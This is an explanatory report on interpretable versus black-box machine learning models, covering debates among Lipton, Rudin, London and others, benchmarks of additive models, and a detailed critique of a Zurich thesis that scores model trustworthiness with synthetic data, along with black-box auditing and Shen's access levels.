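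A model is *decomposable* if each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive meaning. The readmission model is decomposable but, in practice, not simulatable. Because the model is so large, Caruana and colleagues examined one patient at a time and sorted the terms by how much each contributed. One patient had a 93% predicted chance of readmission. The top four terms were all counts of inpatient stays: 40 in total, 19 in the past year, 10 in six months and 4 in three months. Together they added 1.11 points, which roughly triples the odds.

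*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model will settle on a unique solution, even with new data, but they cannot prove this for modern deep learning. A hospital that retrains its model every month might care more about this guarantee than about any single curve.

These properties can conflict. Lipton points out that linear models often need heavily engineered inputs to match a neural network, and the weights are not intuitive when doctors don't recognise the inputs. Even a plain weight can mislead, since flu vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Lipton concludes that no type of model is interpretable in itself, and that a compact neural network could be more transparent than a very deep decision tree.

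### Ranking families of models

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a widely used survey by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, turns Lipton's three properties into nested grades. Every simulatable model is also decomposable, and every decomposable model is also algorithmically transparent. To make the grades nest, the survey redefines the lowest one, algorithmic transparency. Lipton used the term for training, but in the survey it means that a user can understand how the model gets from input to output, if necessary with mathematical tools.

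The survey then grades families of models. Linear and logistic regression, decision trees, nearest-neighbour methods, rule lists, additive models and Bayesian networks can all reach the top grade, but their grade falls as they become larger or more complicated. For example, a small decision tree is simulatable, a larger one is only decomposable, and one with many complicated features is only algorithmically transparent. Tree ensembles, support vector machines and neural networks fail all three grades in the survey's table, and users need a separate method to explain them.

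This is convenient for a hospital that has to choose a method before it has a model. But the lower half of the table ignores size, which matters a great deal in the upper half. According to the survey, a network with a single unit is simulatable, yet multi-layer networks of any size fail in its table. Other rankings by family can even rate a small network as less interpretable than a collection of a thousand trees.

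Facchini and Termine object to ranking model families, because what counts as opaque depends on the user and the purpose. A molecular biologist who wants to know how mutations cause a disease would find a decision tree and a neural network equally opaque, since neither describes the mechanism. Some neuroscientists who study vision consider neural networks more transparent than decision trees, because the networks resemble what they are meant to explain. This is a fair criticism of using a single ranking for all purposes, but it matters less for a narrow task such as finding the asthma rule, where readable terms clearly help.

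Lipton's categories remain in use. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, label each method they test by its main kind of transparency. They count decision trees as simulatable and additive models as decomposable. They do not compare interpretability across families because they see no objective way to do it.

### Explaining a black box or replacing it

The researchers in the 1990s could have kept the neural network and tried to explain it. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, divide the work on black boxes into four problems:

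- *Model explanation*: find a readable model that imitates the whole black box, such as a decision tree trained on the network's predictions.
- *Outcome explanation*: give the reasons for one prediction, such as a single patient's risk.
- *Inspection*: draw a picture of the black box's behaviour, such as a graph of how its predictions change with age.
- *Transparent box design*: train a readable model on the original data and use it in place of a black box.

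The additive model belongs to the last group. It is an *inherently interpretable model*, meaning its designers restricted its form so that people can follow it directly. The other three approaches produce *post-hoc explanations*, accounts of a model's behaviour that a separate method generates afterwards.

Guidotti and colleagues judge an imitation by its *accuracy*, which is how often its predictions match what happened, and its *fidelity*, which is how often they match the black box's predictions. A decision tree could agree with the neural network on 95% of patients, yet doctors could still learn nothing from it about asthma if the disagreements were concentrated among asthmatics. The definitions also don't specify whether the investigator can query the black box at will or has only a fixed set of past decisions. Guidotti and colleagues set this question aside because they found too little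 research on it.

LIME and SHAP are two of the best-known methods for explaining single predictions. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of a patient's record, collects the model's prediction for each and fits a small linear model to the results. The linear model's weights show which features matter most for records similar to that patient's. SHAP uses a method from game theory for dividing a payoff fairly among players. It takes the difference between the patient's prediction and an average prediction, and divides it among the features according to how much the prediction changes when each feature's value is included.

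A SHAP chart looks much like the table for the 86-year-old woman because both list contributions that add up to a prediction. But the additive model calculates its prediction from those contributions, and its score for a given temperature is the same for every patient, apart from any pair terms. SHAP calculates contributions after a model has made its prediction, and the same temperature can have a different contribution for another patient.

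Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), who developed LIME, defend this approach in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*. They accept that interpretable models are sometimes as accurate as other models, but consider using only interpretable models a severe limitation. A method that treats any model as a black-box function lets developers choose the model freely and change the form of explanation to suit the user. It also needs only black-box access, so outsiders can use it if they can send enough queries.

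Applying LIME or SHAP to the network's predictions for a few asthmatic patients would probably have shown that asthma lowered the predicted risk. Fixing the problem would have been harder, because a neural network has no single asthma term to change.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin thinks that for high-stakes decisions people should use inherently interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes. Her main argument is that an explanation with perfect fidelity to the black box would be an equivalent model that people could read, so nobody would need the black box. Any other explanation must be wrong in some cases. If it is wrong for a tenth of patients, a doctor can't tell whether the patient in front of her is one of them.

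An explanation can reproduce every prediction of a model and still describe a different calculation. For example, a model that predicts rearrest might use age and criminal history but not race. An imitation that used race could make nearly the same predictions, because the three are correlated in the data. Rudin prefers to call such imitations "summaries of predictions". Some explanations give too little information to be useful. Heat maps that mark which parts of an image a classifier uses can be nearly identical for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute".

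This view is now common among researchers who work with tabular data. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) repeats the warning that LIME and SHAP may not accurately reflect a model's reasoning, and says that inherently interpretable models are often preferable when the stakes are high.

But an imperfect explanation can still be useful. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, an article in the *Hastings Center Report*, argues that approximations can help users understand how a system works, make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate and help clinicians justify their decisions. Rudin concedes a similar point about a neural network that read chest X-rays. The network had picked up on the word "portable" in the image, which identifies the type of X-ray machine, and Rudin thinks that even a post-hoc explanation would have revealed this.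 It seems reasonable to use these methods to look for faults, as long as nobody assumes that a model has no faults because its explanation shows none.

### London's reply

The philosopher Alex John London rejects a general requirement that medical models be interpretable. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and nobody is yet sure why lithium stabilises mood. Doctors trust such drugs because of experience and trials. Plausible explanations, on the other hand, have done serious harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because of a theory that removing more tissue would keep cancer from returning, until trials showed the theory was false. London argues that less accurate models lead to missed diagnoses and unnecessary tests, and that regulators should ask whether a model has proved accurate at a specific task.

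London also reads the asthma case differently, arguing that the model correctly estimated the risk of death under the care that patients normally receive, which was what its data could show. The mistake was using it to estimate the risk without that care. On this view, the remedy is to understand what the data can support and restrict the model to validated uses. Readable models could even make matters worse if doctors mistake a correlation on a graph for a cause they can treat.

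London is right about what the model predicted, and Caruana and colleagues agree that their graphs are not causal. But someone has to notice that the data do not fit the decision. In the pneumonia project, people noticed because they could read a rule about asthma. Without the rule, they might have identified the asthma problem by thinking hard about intensive care, but they probably would not have found every affected group. The graphs later led them to suspect the same problem with chest pain and chronic lung disease.

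The comparison with drugs also sets a demanding standard. A randomized trial of lithium tests what happens when doctors give it to patients, whereas an AUC from old records measures only how well a model predicts outcomes it didn't influence. London accepts this and asks for trials in real clinical use before deployment. A trial of the neural network might have revealed the asthma problem, but possibly only after asthmatic patients had been sent home. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, imagines a model trained on a million patients with an AUC of 0.95, and says it still isn't safe to use until a human expert can understand and edit it.

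Other writers take positions between these two. In *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) answer the charge that putting interpretability first is a "lethal prejudice" by pointing out that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box. An accurate model can't save patients if doctors ignore it. Blackman reviews arguments on both sides and finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks an explanation.

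### Does interpretability cost accuracy?

Much of this dispute depends on whether black boxes predict better than interpretable models. Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well. London objects to giving up accuracy for interpretability, but that objection has little force when the interpretable model is just as accurate.

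Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy must *necessarily* be traded for interpretability, at least for data with meaningful features, such as the columns of a medical record. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came from reading the models, finding errors in the data and starting again. Benchmarks don't measure these gains because they compare methods on data that can't be corrected.

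Recent benchmarks mostly support Rudin. Kruschel and colleagues compared seven kinds of additive model with five black boxes on 20 datasets and found the additive models competitive, which Billa and colleagues call strong evidence against the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, on 300 datasets. Its additive model with pairwise interactions ranked in the top third of more than 30 methods, close to the leading black boxes.

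They also tested how models handle new cases that differ from the training data. They removed solid regions from 40 datasets, trained on the remaining data and tested on the removed regions, as if a hospital had no records of middle-aged patients with moderate fevers and then had to treat some. The additive model lost less accuracy than LightGBM, a leading method that combines many decision trees. This is encouraging, but it would not have solved the asthma problem, because the relationship between features and outcomes stayed the same in these tests, whereas sending asthmatics home would have changed it.

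However, *Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (2025) reports that additive models built from neural networks often perform worse than methods without the additive restriction. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) finds additive models competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small datasets. But it also says that boosted decision trees generally outperform neural networks on such data, which makes them a harder comparison for additive models.

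Additive models also differ in how interpretable they are. The model Dimitriadis and colleagues tested includes a term for every pair of features. On the pneumonia data that would mean up to 1,035 heat maps instead of 10, although a penalty in training discourages terms that contribute little. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, complains that the heat maps from popular additive methods are often so irregular that practitioners can't check them against what they know. Koike's alternative restricts each heat map to a simple smooth hump. On six datasets it was about as accurate as additive models without pairs and came close to those with pairs. So a trade-off may reappear among interpretable models, between those people can read in principle and those they can actually check.

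For tables of meaningful features, additive models seem to lose little accuracy on average, but a hospital can't assume that they will lose none on its own patients. Billa and colleagues compared interpretable methods with one another on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a patient will die of pneumonia. The properties of a dataset gave little help in choosing a method in advance, so the hospital would have to try several, and some of the simplest models take much longer to train. Rudin's weaker proposal suits this situation because it would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives were, so that a buyer could judge what the extra accuracy was worth.

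None of this evidence extends to images or text, where deep learning has a large advantage. Rudin believes that designers can build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy, but people who want to understand a language model mostly have to study it after training.

### What a doctor, an auditor and a patient can check

The grades are most useful as a guide to what each person could do with a model. The table uses "algorithmic transparency" in Lipton's sense and assumes everyone is allowed to see the model.

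| | Doctor | Auditor | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Simulatable** | Recalculate a score and see what the model leaves out | Work through every rule and how the rules combine | Recalculate her own score |
| **Decomposable** | See which terms raised this patient's risk | Compare each curve with medical knowledge | See which entries in her record counted most, and correct a wrong one |
| **Algorithmically transparent** | Little | Retrain on the same data and confirm that the same model comes out | Little |
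| **Post-hoc explanation only** | Get a clue about what drove a prediction | Find suspicious patterns to test further | Get an approximate reason that she cannot verify |

Doctors gain the most from decomposability, because they often have information that isn't in the model's inputs. If the 86-year-old woman's thermometer was faulty, her doctor can subtract the point for fever, which lowers her estimated risk from 30% to about 14%. With a neural network, the doctor would have to enter a new temperature and accept whatever risk it predicted.

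An auditor can read a curve and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) describes additive models that predict about equally well but have visibly different curves. The jump in pneumonia risk at 67 might therefore reflect retirement and changes in health insurance, as Caruana and colleagues suggest, or it might disappear in another model that is just as accurate. *FlagGAM* (2026), which presents an additive model built from simple rules, warns that such rules can reflect bias or measurement error, and it advises against using them as diagnostic thresholds without checking them against expert knowledge. As with COMPAS, the auditor also needs local outcomes to judge whether the model is trustworthy.

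People who can edit a model are also responsible for its predictions, and a black box can hide that responsibility. If doctors delete the asthma term, the model predicts the same risk for asthmatics as for otherwise similar patients, which is still too low if asthmatics' risk without hospital care is much higher. If they redraw the term, they have to choose a number that the data can't supply, because few asthmatics in the records went without intensive treatment. Whoever picks the number is making a medical judgement, and a patient sent home can reasonably ask that person to defend it.

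## The Zurich taxonomy and its trust scores

The pneumonia researchers had their patients' records and could test any model they built, but a hospital that wants an outside opinion on its model often can't share such records. Gagulic's master's thesis, submitted at the University of Zurich in August 2023, is about how much an assessor can still find out without them. It sorts models by how hard they are to interpret and by what information about them is missing, then calculates a "trust score" with and without the data.

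Gagulic's student thesis tests its method on two models, so its numbers are more useful as examples than as evidence about models in general. They are useful examples because Gagulic reports most of the intermediate scores, which lets readers redo the arithmetic.

### Four grades and three states of information

The thesis has four grades of model:

- *Simple models* are decision trees and linear models, including logistic regression. A person can follow a tree's branches as if-then rules or read a linear model's weights.
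- *Understandable models* are random forests and gradient boosting, which combine many decision trees, and k-nearest neighbours, which classifies a case by looking at the most similar past cases.
- *Models that are hard to interpret* are ordinary neural networks and support vector machines, which often move the data into extra dimensions before drawing a boundary between classes.
- *Highly complex models* are deep neural networks, which have many layers.

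The other scale has three states: the assessor knows everything, lacks the training and testing dataset, or does not know the model's architecture. Any grade can occur in any state. Most of the examples below are illustrations, but the diabetes forest is one of the two models that Gagulic tested.

| | Everything known | Dataset missing | Architecture unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Simple** | Points score published with its data | Points score published without its data | Secret points score, public data |
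| **Understandable** | Diabetes forest with its patient records | The same forest without the records | Forest behind an interface, public data |
| **Hard to interpret** | Small neural network published with its data | Fraud detector whose bank withholds customer records | Small network inside a sealed product, public data |
| **Highly complex** | Language model with public weights and data | Open-weight language model, private data | Language model behind an interface, public data |

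Separating the two kinds of missing information is a good idea because they block different checks. But the grid has no column for models whose data and architecture are both hidden, such as COMPAS and many language models accessed through an interface. The grid's placement of the model families is also disputable. For example, the survey by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues groups forests with neural networks.

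### From 23 metrics to one score

*A Framework Quantifying Trustworthiness of Supervised Machine and Deep Learning Models* (Huertas Celdran, Kreischer and colleagues, 2023) describes a web application that calculates the trust score, which predates the thesis. A user uploads a model, its training and test data, and a *FactSheet*, a short document about the model's purpose, data and training. The software computes up to 23 metrics, grouped into four pillars. The last column of the table shows what can still be computed for a simple model when the dataset is missing.

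| Pillar | Metrics | Left without the data |
|---|---|---|
| **Fairness** (7) | Underfitting, overfitting, class balance, statistical parity difference, equal opportunity difference, average odds difference, disparate impact | None |
| **Explainability** (4) | Algorithm class, correlated features, feature relevance, model size | Algorithm class, feature relevance |
| **Robustness** (7) | Confidence score, clique method, loss sensitivity, CLEVER score, three simulated attacks | None |
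| **Accountability** (5) | Normalization, missing data, regularization, train/test split, FactSheet completeness | Regularization, FactSheet completeness |

The metrics come in different units, so a mapping function converts each one to a mark, nominally from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). A weighted average of the marks gives the pillar score, and an average of the four pillar scores gives the trust score. The pillars have equal weight by default, but the metrics within them need not. For explainability, the default is:

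*score = 0.55 × algorithm class + 0.15 × correlated features + 0.15 × feature relevance + 0.15 × model size*

Algorithm class is a rating that the designers gave each type of model in advance. More than half of the explainability score therefore depends only on a model's type.

Huertas Celdran and colleagues admit that the mapping "could involve some arbitrary decisions", and they let users change the thresholds and weights. This makes sense for a company comparing its own models, but two scores are comparable only if they come from the same settings, and a developer who wants a better score can look for settings that produce one.

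The pillars also measure less than their names suggest. In the paper's own test, a model for detecting cyberattacks on Raspberry Pi computers got a fairness score of 2.8 based entirely on underfitting, overfitting and class balance, none of which compares how a model treats different groups of people. The accountability pillar mostly records whether developers trained the model carefully, for example by putting features on a common scale (normalization) or discouraging the model from memorizing its training data (regularization). The FactSheet's fields for an author and contact details are optional, so a model could score fairly well on this pillar even if nobody had to answer for its decisions.

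### Why so much depends on the data

For simple models, an assessor with full information can compute 21 of the 23 metrics. The other two, loss sensitivity and the CLEVER score, apply only to neural networks. The number falls to 16 without the architecture and to 4 without the dataset. No single model allows all 21, because the clique method works only on tree-based models and the three simulated attacks don't work on those models. A single decision tree allows at most 18 metrics and a logistic regression at most 20.

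Hiding the architecture mainly affects explainability. Most of the metrics need little more than a comparison of the model's predictions with actual outcomes, which an assessor can still make by running the model on the data. Without the data, the assessor cannot compute any of the metrics in the fairness and robustness pillars.

Two of the fairness metrics show why some gaps are harder to fill than others. *Disparate impact* is a ratio:

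*DI = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | P = 1) / Pr(Ŷ = 1 | P = 0)*

Here *Ŷ* = 1 means that the model predicts the favourable outcome, such as approval for a loan. *P* is 1 for people in a protected group, such as women, and 0 for everyone else. *Equal opportunity difference* adds the true outcome *Y*:

*EOD = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | P = 1, Y = y) − Pr(Ŷ = 1 | P = 0, Y = y)*

With *y* = 1, it compares the model's approval rates for women and men who would repay, and with *y* = 0, for those who would not.

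Suppose a model approves 40 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men. Disparate impact is 0.8, regardless of who would repay. Suppose also that 60 of the women and 60 of the men would repay, and that the model approves 36 of those women and 45 of those men. Among people who would repay, the approval rates are then 60% for women and 75% for men, a difference of −15 percentage points. But if only 48 of the women would repay and the model approves the same 36, their rate is also 75% and the difference is zero. The model's predictions are identical in both cases, so an assessor can't tell them apart by rerunning the model.

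ProPublica computed the *y* = 0 version of this metric when it compared people who did not reoffend, and it didn't need Northpointe's development data. An assessor who can collect new cases with known outcomes could therefore compute many of the missing metrics without the original dataset. Gagulic considers only an assessor who has no data.

### A diabetes model without its patients

The first test model is a random forest of 1,000 trees that predicts whether a person has diabetes from eight features, including age, body mass index (BMI) and blood glucose. The data are public, so Gagulic could calculate the full score and then simulate a hospital refusing to upload its records. The forest classified 97.0% of the test cases correctly, but a model that always predicted "no" would be correct about 92% of the time, because only about 8% of the people in the data have diabetes.

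With the data, the software computed 18 metrics. Without the data, it computed 4.

| Pillar | With the data | Data withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 4.0 | 0 |
| Explainability | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| Robustness | 4.0 | 0 |
| Accountability | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| **Trust score** | **3.7** | **1.1** |

The forest is the same in both columns. Its score fell by 2.6 points largely because the software counts an empty pillar as zero, which is below the lowest score on the official scale. Within a pillar, the software instead leaves out any missing metric and spreads its weight over the others.

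If the software treated pillars the same way, the score without the data would be the average of the two remaining pillars' scores, 3.8 and 0.5, or 2.15. With the data, those two pillars average 3.4. The zeros therefore account for about 1.1 points of the fall. Losing two pillars with good scores accounts for another 0.3, and losing metrics within the two remaining pillars accounts for the other 1.25.

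In accountability, for example, the forest had full marks for its handling of missing data and its split between training and test cases, but an assessor needs the dataset to compute either metric. Without it, only regularization and FactSheet completeness were left, and the forest scored badly on both. Feature relevance also dropped, from 5 to 3, because the software could not run SHAP without data and used the forest's built-in estimate of feature importance instead.

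Gagulic rightly calls the score of 1.1 misleading. The score of 2.15 is less misleading, but it still isn't an estimate of the full score, because it averages whatever is left.

### Replacing the records with invented patients

The proposed remedy is to make up a dataset. Common methods for generating synthetic data learn from real records, which the assessor doesn't have in this case. Instead, the model's owner describes each feature separately, and can choose between two levels of detail:

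- *MUST*, the more private version, requires each feature's name, type, minimum, maximum and unique values, such as the list of smoking categories.
- *MAY* adds the mean, the variance and the skew, which measures whether the values have a longer tail on one side.

For each numerical feature, the generator then picks at most about ten values. In the MUST version, these are evenly spaced. In the MAY version, the generator draws 10,000 random numbers from a skewed bell curve with the given statistics and picks values at equal steps of cumulative probability, so they lie closer together where the real data are probably dense. In Gagulic's example, a feature runs from 1 to 15 and has a mean of 11. The MUST version produces 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 15, with an average of 8. The MAY version produces 1, 3, 4, 6, 9, 11, 12, 13, 14 and 15, with an average of 8.8, which is only a little closer to 11.

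The generator then creates one row for every possible combination of values. With ten values for each of its four numerical features, the diabetes table would contain 720,000 invented patients. Finally, the assessor runs the model on every row and uses the predictions as labels.

This raises the number of computable metrics for the forest from 4 to 7 by adding disparate impact, model size and the clique method. Equal opportunity difference still cannot be computed because an invented patient has no true diagnosis.

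| Pillar | With the data | MUST | MAY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 4.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Explainability | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Robustness | 4.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Accountability | 2.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Trust score** | **3.7** | **3.0** | **3.2** |

About two thirds of the totals' improvement over 1.1 comes from fairness, which went from 0 to a score higher than the true one. The true fairness score averages seven metrics, while the synthetic score uses only disparate impact, on which the forest got a 5. The total is close to 3.7 partly because this overestimate offsets underestimates of robustness and accountability.

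A more basic problem with measuring disparate impact this way is that the table contains every combination, so its invented women have exactly the same ages, incomes and illnesses as its invented men. Suppose a lender's model ignores gender and approves anyone with a high income. On the synthetic table it approves the same share of women and men, so the disparate impact ratio is 1. If the women among the real applicants earn less than the men, the real ratio is below 1. The synthetic measure can detect a model that uses gender directly, but it misses any disadvantage that arises because gender is correlated with another feature the model uses.

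Switching from MUST to MAY would not help with this, because the additional statistics still describe one feature at a time. Gagulic suggests adding correlations in future work for a different reason, which is to exclude unrealistic rows such as an 80-year-old man with a BMI of 10. The generator also makes every category equally common, so half of the invented patients have heart disease, compared with about 3% of the real ones.

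The number of combinations limits the method to small tables. Eight features with eight values each give 16.8 million rows, which took just over 80 seconds to generate. Gagulic considers the approach practical for around ten features. The pneumonia records had 46 features, so even with only two values per feature, the table would need about 70 trillion rows.

Synthetic data made from real records can also be hard to trust. In *Auditing and Generating Synthetic Data with Controllable Trust Trade-offs*, Belgodere, Dognin and colleagues (2023) call assessing the trustworthiness of such datasets "a critical challenge" and propose a framework for auditing them. A table built from a few summary statistics probably needs at least as much checking, and the assessor has no original records to compare it with.

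A hospital could avoid most of these problems by running the public scoring code on its own computers and sharing only the results. Outsiders would have to trust the hospital to report the results honestly, but they already have to trust the minimums, maximums and means it gives the generator.

### The credit model

The second test model is a neural network that predicts credit risk, trained on data from the public competition Home Credit Default Risk. Gagulic used eight of the 122 features in the data, including income, family size, gender and whether the applicant owns a car. The network's accuracy was 96%, and again only about 8% of cases are in the smaller class.

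| Pillar | With the data | Data withheld | MUST and MAY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 4.1 | 0 | 5.0 |
| Explainability | 2.2 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Robustness | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Accountability | 2.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Trust score** | **2.9** | **0.4** | **2.6** |

Leaving out the empty pillars would raise the score computed without the data from 0.4 to 0.75. Using the synthetic data raises the score to 2.6, but the fairness score is again too high and based on disparate impact alone.

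MUST and MAY gave identical scores for the network, so the only evidence that the additional statistics help is the clique method's result for the diabetes forest. An owner worried about privacy would have little reason to provide those statistics.

The exact match on robustness is partly a coincidence. The confidence score can't be computed from synthetic data, but its mark happened to equal the average of the other two, so leaving it out didn't change the average. The network got 1, the worst possible mark, for loss sensitivity and 5, the best, for the CLEVER score, although both metrics are meant to show how strongly it reacts to small changes in its input. The robustness score of 3.0 suggests middling robustness and hides this disagreement, which anyone relying on the network would want explained.

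### Reporting a range

Gagulic noticed that a fairness score based on one metric shouldn't count as much as one based on seven, and proposes replacing each pillar score with a range. The lower end assumes that every missing metric would have scored 0, and the upper end that every one would have scored 5:

*lower = pillar score × (metrics computed / all applicable metrics)*

*upper = lower + 5 × (metrics missing / all applicable metrics)*

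The forest's synthetic fairness score ranges from 5 × 1/7, or 0.7, to 0.7 + 5 × 6/7, or 5.0. The thesis takes the midpoint, 2.9, as the corrected pillar score. The last column below averages the pillar ranges to give a range for the whole trust score, but the thesis doesn't calculate this overall range.

| Diabetes forest | Original score | Corrected score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the data | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
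| Data withheld | 1.1 | 2.5 | 0.5–4.4 |
| MUST | 3.0 | 2.7 | 1.3–4.1 |
| MAY | 3.2 | 2.9 | 1.4–4.2 |

After the correction, synthetic data improve the score by 0.2 to 0.4 points instead of about 2. Most of the apparent benefit came from no longer counting empty pillars as zero, which doesn't require synthetic data.

The midpoints can also mislead. An empty pillar always gets 2.5, so a terrible model and an excellent one would both look average if their owners withheld enough information. The ranges are more informative, because a hospital manager who reads "between 0.5 and 4.4" can tell that the assessor knows very little about the model. Gagulic calls the ranges confidence intervals, but they are best and worst cases with no probability attached. They are also calculated as if the synthetic metrics were accurate, so they don't account for the problem with disparate impact.

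### A "highly complex" network with 112 parameters

The credit model is also a good test of the four grades. Gagulic classifies it as a deep neural network and therefore as highly complex. It has eight inputs, one hidden layer of ten units and two outputs, which gives 8 × 10 + 10 × 2 = 100 connection weights. Adding the usual bias for each hidden and output unit brings the total to 112 parameters. The diabetes forest, which counts as understandable, has 1,000 trees. Even if each tree had only one split, the forest would contain 1,000 feature choices and 1,000 thresholds, and real trees usually have many more splits.

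The thesis describes deep networks as having numerous hidden layers, so by that definition this network belongs one grade lower, among the models that are hard to interpret. It would still rank as less interpretable than the forest. Yet a person with a calculator could work through the network's prediction for one applicant in perhaps half an hour, while doing the same for the forest would mean following a path through each of the 1,000 trees. In Lipton's terms, the network is closer to being simulatable.

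Someone could reasonably prefer the forest for one reason. Each of its questions is about something a doctor recognises, such as whether a patient's BMI is above a certain value, whereas each hidden unit in the network mixes all eight inputs into a number with no obvious meaning. But the comparison shows that the grade doesn't measure how much work it takes to follow a particular model.

The trust score might have corrected for this, since it includes a metric called model size. Huertas Celdran and colleagues define it as the number of parameters, but according to Gagulic the software counts the input features instead. Both models have eight features, so the metric can't distinguish the model with 112 parameters from the one with 1,000 trees. The thesis's appendix contains code for counting trees, nodes and parameters, and using it would be an improvement.

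The explainability score therefore depends mostly on the model's family label. The network got 1 for algorithm class, and the forest's other marks imply that it got 4. At a weight of 0.55, this three-point difference accounts for about 1.65 of the 2.2 points between their explainability scores. An assessor who has the model can judge its explainability better by checking its actual size and whether its users can understand its inputs and intermediate steps.

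### Related work from the same group

The Zurich group has also worked on *federated learning*, in which training data never leave their owners. Several hospitals, for example, could train a shared model by exchanging updates to its weights while each kept its own patient records. *FederatedTrust* (Sánchez Sánchez, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues, 2023), which first appeared a few months before the thesis, scores such models with six pillars and more than 30 metrics. It adds privacy and the organisation of the federation to the original four pillars.

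*Assessing the Sustainability and Trustworthiness of Federated Learning Models* (Feng, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues, 2023) was first posted two months after the thesis. It builds on those six pillars and not on Gagulic's grid, although Feng and Huertas Celdrán supervised the thesis. Its method needs no invented patients, because the participants report metrics and statistics about their own data, and it explicitly assumes that they do so honestly. This may be reasonable among hospitals that chose to cooperate, but an outside auditor is usually brought in because someone doubts the owner's claims. The group does not seem to have tested the grid or the data generator on any further models.

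Feng and colleagues add a seventh pillar, sustainability, which includes the carbon intensity of the electricity used in training. As printed, the formula that maps hardware efficiency to a score is reversed, so it gives the best score to the processors that do the least work per watt.

Researchers outside Zurich have chosen different components for trust scores. *Benchmarking Trust* proposes a score whose components include fairness, robustness, integrity and explainability, and notes that trustworthiness has no universally accepted definition. The choice of components can change a model's score even if the model behaves the same way. If a hospital trained its diabetes model using electricity from coal, the sustainability pillar would lower the model's trust score, but the model would be no more likely to misdiagnose a patient.

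## Models that can only be queried

Many companies offer only black-box access to their models through an API, and often charge for each query. Outsiders who want to know whether such a model works have to send it inputs and study the outputs.

Online platforms use such services to find hate speech. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested five of them with about five million queries. Only one provider disclosed what type of model it used, and three did not give the model's date. But the researchers had four datasets of texts labeled as hateful or not, so they could count how often each service missed hate speech and how often it flagged harmless text.

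All five services did badly on implicit hate speech, which belittles people through stereotypes or irony instead of slurs, especially when it targeted LGBTQIA+ people. They also flagged text that argued against hate speech or reclaimed a slur, and they often treated words such as "black" as signs of hate. A platform can act on findings like these without access to the models' weights. Two of the services were free to query, and Microsoft's cost $0.40 per 1,000 calls. The slowest service accepted only one query per second, so a million queries would take about 12 days.

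With suitable records, queries can even reveal the influence of a feature that the model never receives. Adler, Falk and colleagues (2016), in *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence*, give the example of a lender that ignores race but uses postcodes, which in a segregated city amount to nearly the same thing. Their method alters the records until nobody could predict the hidden feature from the others. If women in the data earn less than men, for instance, the auditor moves the lowest-paid woman and the lowest-paid man to the midpoint between their incomes, and does the same at every other rank. The auditor repeats this for the other features and sends the altered records to the model:

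*influence = accuracy on the original records − accuracy on the altered records*

Gagulic could not have detected such a proxy with the invented applicants, because their features were uncorrelated. Adler and colleagues' method adjusts one feature at a time, so a combination of features might still reveal the hidden one.

### Shen's ladder

*Trust in AI* (Shen, 2022) ranks people's access to a model in four levels. This report adds the examples for levels 0, 1 and 3.

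| Level | What the person can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | Nothing, because she does not know the model exists | A loan applicant who thinks a clerk decided |
| **1** | See some inputs and outputs | Eric Loomis, who saw his COMPAS answers and scores |
| **2** | Run the model at will, without seeing inside | A user of Google Translate |
| **3** | Run the model and understand how it decides | A doctor with the additive pneumonia model |

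Level 3, the top level, requires both access to a model and an understanding of how it works. Someone who downloads a large language model therefore falls between levels 2 and 3, with more access than level 2 allows but less understanding than level 3 requires.

Shen argues that level 2 is both necessary and sufficient for trust, while interpretability is neither. The argument starts from what it means to trust a model. Trust has to be trust *to do something*, which Shen writes down as a contract with three parts:

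*C = (P, {T₁, T₂, …}, S)*

*P* is the distribution of inputs that the model will meet in use. Each *T* is a task that measures something about its behaviour on those inputs, and *S* turns the measurements into a pass (1) or a fail (0). For a moderation service, *P* might be the posts on one forum, the tasks might measure the two error rates, and *S* might require the service to flag under 2% of harmless posts and miss under 10% of hateful ones. The model's trustworthiness is then a probability:

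*Pr(S(f, {T₁, T₂, …}, P) = 1 | B)*

Here *f* is the model and *B* is the available evidence about its behaviour. *Behaviour certificate* is Shen's term for a piece of this evidence together with the conclusion someone draws from it.

Under this definition of trust, being able to run the model on any data is sufficient to check it, because the contract covers only inputs and outputs. Interpretability is therefore not necessary. Shen argues that it isn't sufficient either, using software as an example. Programmers can trust a short program after reading it, but they test long ones, and some programs have behaviour that nobody can determine without running them. Like London, Shen also appeals to drug trials.

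Shen claims that running the model is necessary for "many real problems", which is a weaker claim than the paper's title suggests. Shen accepts that reading the model can be enough when both the model and the contract are simple. In those cases the two levels are hard to separate, since anyone who can follow a points score can also run it by hand.

### Where running the model is not enough

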